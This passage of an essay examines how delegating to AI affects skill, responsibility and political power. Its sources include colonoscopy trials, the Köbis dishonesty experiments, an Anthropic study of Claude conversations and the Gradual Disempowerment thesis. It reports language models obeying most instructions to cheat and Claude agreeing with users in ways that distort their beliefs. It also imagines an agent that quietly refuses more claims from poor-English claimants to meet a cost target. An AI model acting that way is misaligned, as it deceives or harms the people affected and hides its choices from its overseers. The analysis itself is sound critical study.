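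| Procedures in which doctors found a growth | Before the software | With the software | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this effect disappeared once Pedersen and his colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few procedures in the last phase. In a small Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned with AI later did better than those who had not.

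The Norwegian trial weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't refute it. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. The studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish centres had made it part of their routine. Doctors who switch back and forth may come to rely on the highlighting even when it isn't there. That would be worrying for a benefits office, where referees might use software for most appeals but have to decide the unusual ones without it.

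### Ceasing to feel responsible

People can also do through a machine what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to cut benefit payments by 5%. The agent finds that claimants with poor English rarely appeal, and refuses more of their claims. The manager never asked for that and may never learn of it, so they can accept the savings without guilt and ask for another 5% next year.

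Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in 13 experiments, described in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

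| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Typed in each result themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty fell in almost the same way.

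The last figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Someone who moved it one notch may not have thought of that as lying. But that possibility also supports the researchers' explanation that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to state it.

Köbis and his colleagues then let people write instructions in ordinary language, for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. In the die-rolling task, people asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans, and in a similar task about paying tax the difference was small. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60%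 to 95%. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of each instruction reduced cheating the most, but an employer would have to foresee every kind of cheating to write such rules.

These experiments show that people act differently when they delegate, but not that they feel less responsible. Köbis and his colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Only 25 cents was at stake, and nobody faced a victim. The participants did not seem eager to delegate, since 74% of those who had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves said they would rather do it themselves in future.

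People also hid behind others long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people chose a human agent to divide money for them, and tended to pick the agents who gave the least away. Its own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as towards someone whose decision had been randomly handed to the model. This is mildly reassuring about how people respond to delegation by others, but it is little evidence about the conscience of the person who delegates.

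Psychologists have tried to measure more directly the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action. Many use an illusion in which people who press a key on purpose and hear a tone shortly afterwards usually judge the gap to be shorter than it was. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues asked people to supervise a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. As automation increased, the illusion weakened and people reported less control. In 2016 Emilie Caspar and colleagues found a similar weakening when people gave someone a mild electric shock on an experimenter's orders, so automation is not the only cause.

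What the illusion measures is uncertain. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2019 that it was about as strong when people watched a virtual hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves. Feeling less in control is also different from feeling less to blame. A pilot who trusted the autopilot too much might feel very guilty after a crash because they had done so little.

### Treating human choices as facts

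In the 1920s, the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács used "reification" to describe how relations between people come to look like relations between things. The encyclopedia describes a closely related idea, fetishism, in which something people made seems to escape their control and rule over them, as when people talk about "market forces" as if they were weather.

Software could encourage the same habit in a public office:

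1. A committee decides to investigate every claimant with a fraud score above 70. It picks 70 because the agency has only 12 investigators.
2. Engineers program the software to show the words "high risk" for these claimants.
3. Officials who were not at the meeting see only the label, and start talking about high-risk claimants as though the software had discovered a type of person.
4. Investigators find most of their fraud among these claimants, because they hardly look at anyone else. The label now seems to be correct.
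5. The agency doubles its investigators but keeps the threshold, because nobody remembers that it depended on staffing.

A claimant who objects will then hear that she *is* high-risk, and she will have no obvious person to argue with. Australia's Robodebt letters had a similar effect without any AI, by presenting the result of an averaging rule as a debt. But AI might make this more common, because a model's standards are spread across its training and are harder to find than a number in a spreadsheet.

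There is much less experimental evidence for this harm than for lost skill or increased dishonesty. Researchers could test for it by giving people the same unfavourable decision from either an official or a program and counting how many ask who chose the rule. If people asked this just as often about the program's decision, the worry would look exaggerated.

### What people hand over to Claude

The largest study of deference to AI in everyday life, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They regard people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values.

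In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to put the economy first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time. In the last case she still has the skill to write her own comment, so disempowerment in this sense does not require losing skill.

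About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because Claude agreed with something the user already suspected. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

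Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, regretted it at once and told Claude things like "it wasn't me". This is close to what Jaeggi means by failing to identify with one's own actions. Signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs were more common, at 0.048%, but most of these people expressed no regret, so they would be alienated only in the objective sense, if at all.

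In some of the conversations, Claude did something similar to treating choices as facts. It divided the blame for a quarrel into percentages, or estimated the probability that a romantic message would succeed. A percentage makes a guess or a moral opinion look like a measurement. But the study did not examine whether users realised that people at Anthropic had shaped how Claude makes such judgements.

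Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore reward responses that its users might later regret. Risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those on which users gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the increase may only mean that different users started giving feedback.

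The study has no comparison group. People also get bad relationship advice from friends, horoscopes and internet forums, and some of Claude's users might have been worse off with those. The researchers could see only what people typed in a single conversation, so they missed anyone who later regretted a message and never told Claude. Their check on the classifier was also rather loose. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating passed even when the human had chosen "moderate".

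### States that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole populations could lose influence without any AI system ever trying to seize power. They observe that states serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because states need workers to pay taxes, soldiers and police to provide security, and clerks to carry out the law. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate.

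They expect this dependence to weaken roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies that keep human workers, or insist on checking everything the AI does, lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages make up less of the economy, so governments collect more of their taxes from the profits of AI and less from workers.
3. Armies, police forces and public offices also replace people with AI. Fewer people are then in a position to refuse an order, and strikes and protests put less pressure on the government.
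4. Governments have less to gain from educating their citizens, and less to fear from taking away their rights.
5. Companies that profit from automation spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which speeds up everything else.
6. People can no longer command resources or influence what happens, even if elections continue.

In the milder version of this future, crime is low, public services work well and most people may be comfortable, but voters cannot change anything important. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to meet their basic needs. In both, people would be subject to institutions that they or their ancestors built but that they could no longer direct, much as Marx thought workers were subject to the products of their own labor.

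The main evidence for this comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to everybody else. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, so existing institutions may matter more than the source of income. Still, even the richest oil state needs human guards, and AI could remove that need too. The results of Köbis and his colleagues are relevant because human agents refused most instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out most of them.

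Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while a government that ignored an election would face resistance from people it needs. The most important disagreement here is probably whether voting alone can protect people, and no country has yet faced a situation that would test this.

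*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the people hardest to replace would keep their bargaining power. For example, if AI could do everything except maintain power lines, the engineers who maintained them could bring a government to a halt. Counting on such a gap is risky because AI has improved very quickly so far, but a public office can take years to adopt something a model can already do.

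Another objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal AI lawyer and an AI that read every bill, citizens might be harder to ignore than they are now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each system obey its user would be enough, because competition would still push people out of the economy and the state. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but it does not show how strong those incentives are compared with laws that a legislature could pass while voters still have influence.

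Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. Companies and public offices will first use teams of people and AI. If those teams outperform people working alone but produce results that don't reflect their human members' values, important work could drift from what people want while everyone still has a job.

### When deference is harmless

People have always relied on others to decide things for them. Patients take pills they couldn't identify, and defendants let lawyers choose which witnesses to call. Few people would call this alienation, because life would be impossible if everyone had to check everything. Sharma and colleagues say that a doctor could disempower a patient, but that whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer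 write code unaided may have lost nothing important if they now produce better programs.

Delegation can also make people more capable of political action. A claimant who writes poor English may have a good case but be unable to explain it in writing. If a chatbot helps her write an appeal that says what she means, she can contest a decision she would otherwise have had to accept. A rule requiring her to write it alone would not protect her agency in practice.

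Deferring to software differs from deferring to a doctor. When patients rely on doctors, thousands of people still know medicine and can disagree with one another. If the doctors then rely on software, eventually there may be nobody who can tell when it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues give navigating by the stars as an example of a skill that people can lose without being disempowered, because they have GPS. But the US Naval Academy, which had dropped the subject, brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Most sailors can safely lose the skill as long as some navigators still have it.

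### Four tests

Ordinary delegation leaves people able to understand a decision, endorse it, contest it and take it back. An agency could check each of these:

| Test | What to ask | How an agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Can the person explain what they decided and why? | Ask referees to explain some rulings a day later without looking at the draft |
| Endorse | Would they still accept the arrangement if they knew how it worked and how often it failed? | Show them its mistakes before asking |
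| Contest | Can people object to someone who is able to change the result, and the rule behind it? | Count how often complaints have changed a rule |
| Take back | Could people make the decision without the machine, at a price they can afford? | Have staff decide some cases without it |

Nobody needs to pass every test perfectly. A patient having an operation barely understands the anaesthetic, but she has consented to it, could have refused it and can complain afterwards. The legislator with the unread bill, by contrast, can't explain it or really endorse it, even though they could withdraw it at any time. Nobody has taken anything from them, and they could fix the problem by spending an afternoon reading the bill.

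Endorsement is the least reliable test on its own. Claude's users gave higher ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them, and people may like an arrangement mainly because they have forgotten the alternative. The agency should therefore show people the mistakes before asking whether they endorse the arrangement. Even then, some people will knowingly choose to defer, and overruling them would take away the control over their own decisions that the test is meant to protect.

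The ability to take a decision back from software deserves the most attention, because people can lose it without noticing. They may still have a formal right to override the software after the last person who knew how to do the work has retired. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 appeals a year and has its referees decide one in 20 without the software. If each of these took two hours longer, the office would spend 100 extra hours a year. Its staff would stay in practice, and it could check whether their skills were declining. The Polish researchers could check this only because some colonoscopies were still done without AI. The office should choose the cases at random, since referees might otherwise pick the easy ones.

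The same test applies to a whole country. Suppose a parliament is deciding whether to switch off the system that collects taxes and pays pensions. If officials can go back to a slower method within a few weeks, the country has delegated the work. But if pensions would stop for a year, members will probably vote to keep the system whatever they think of it.
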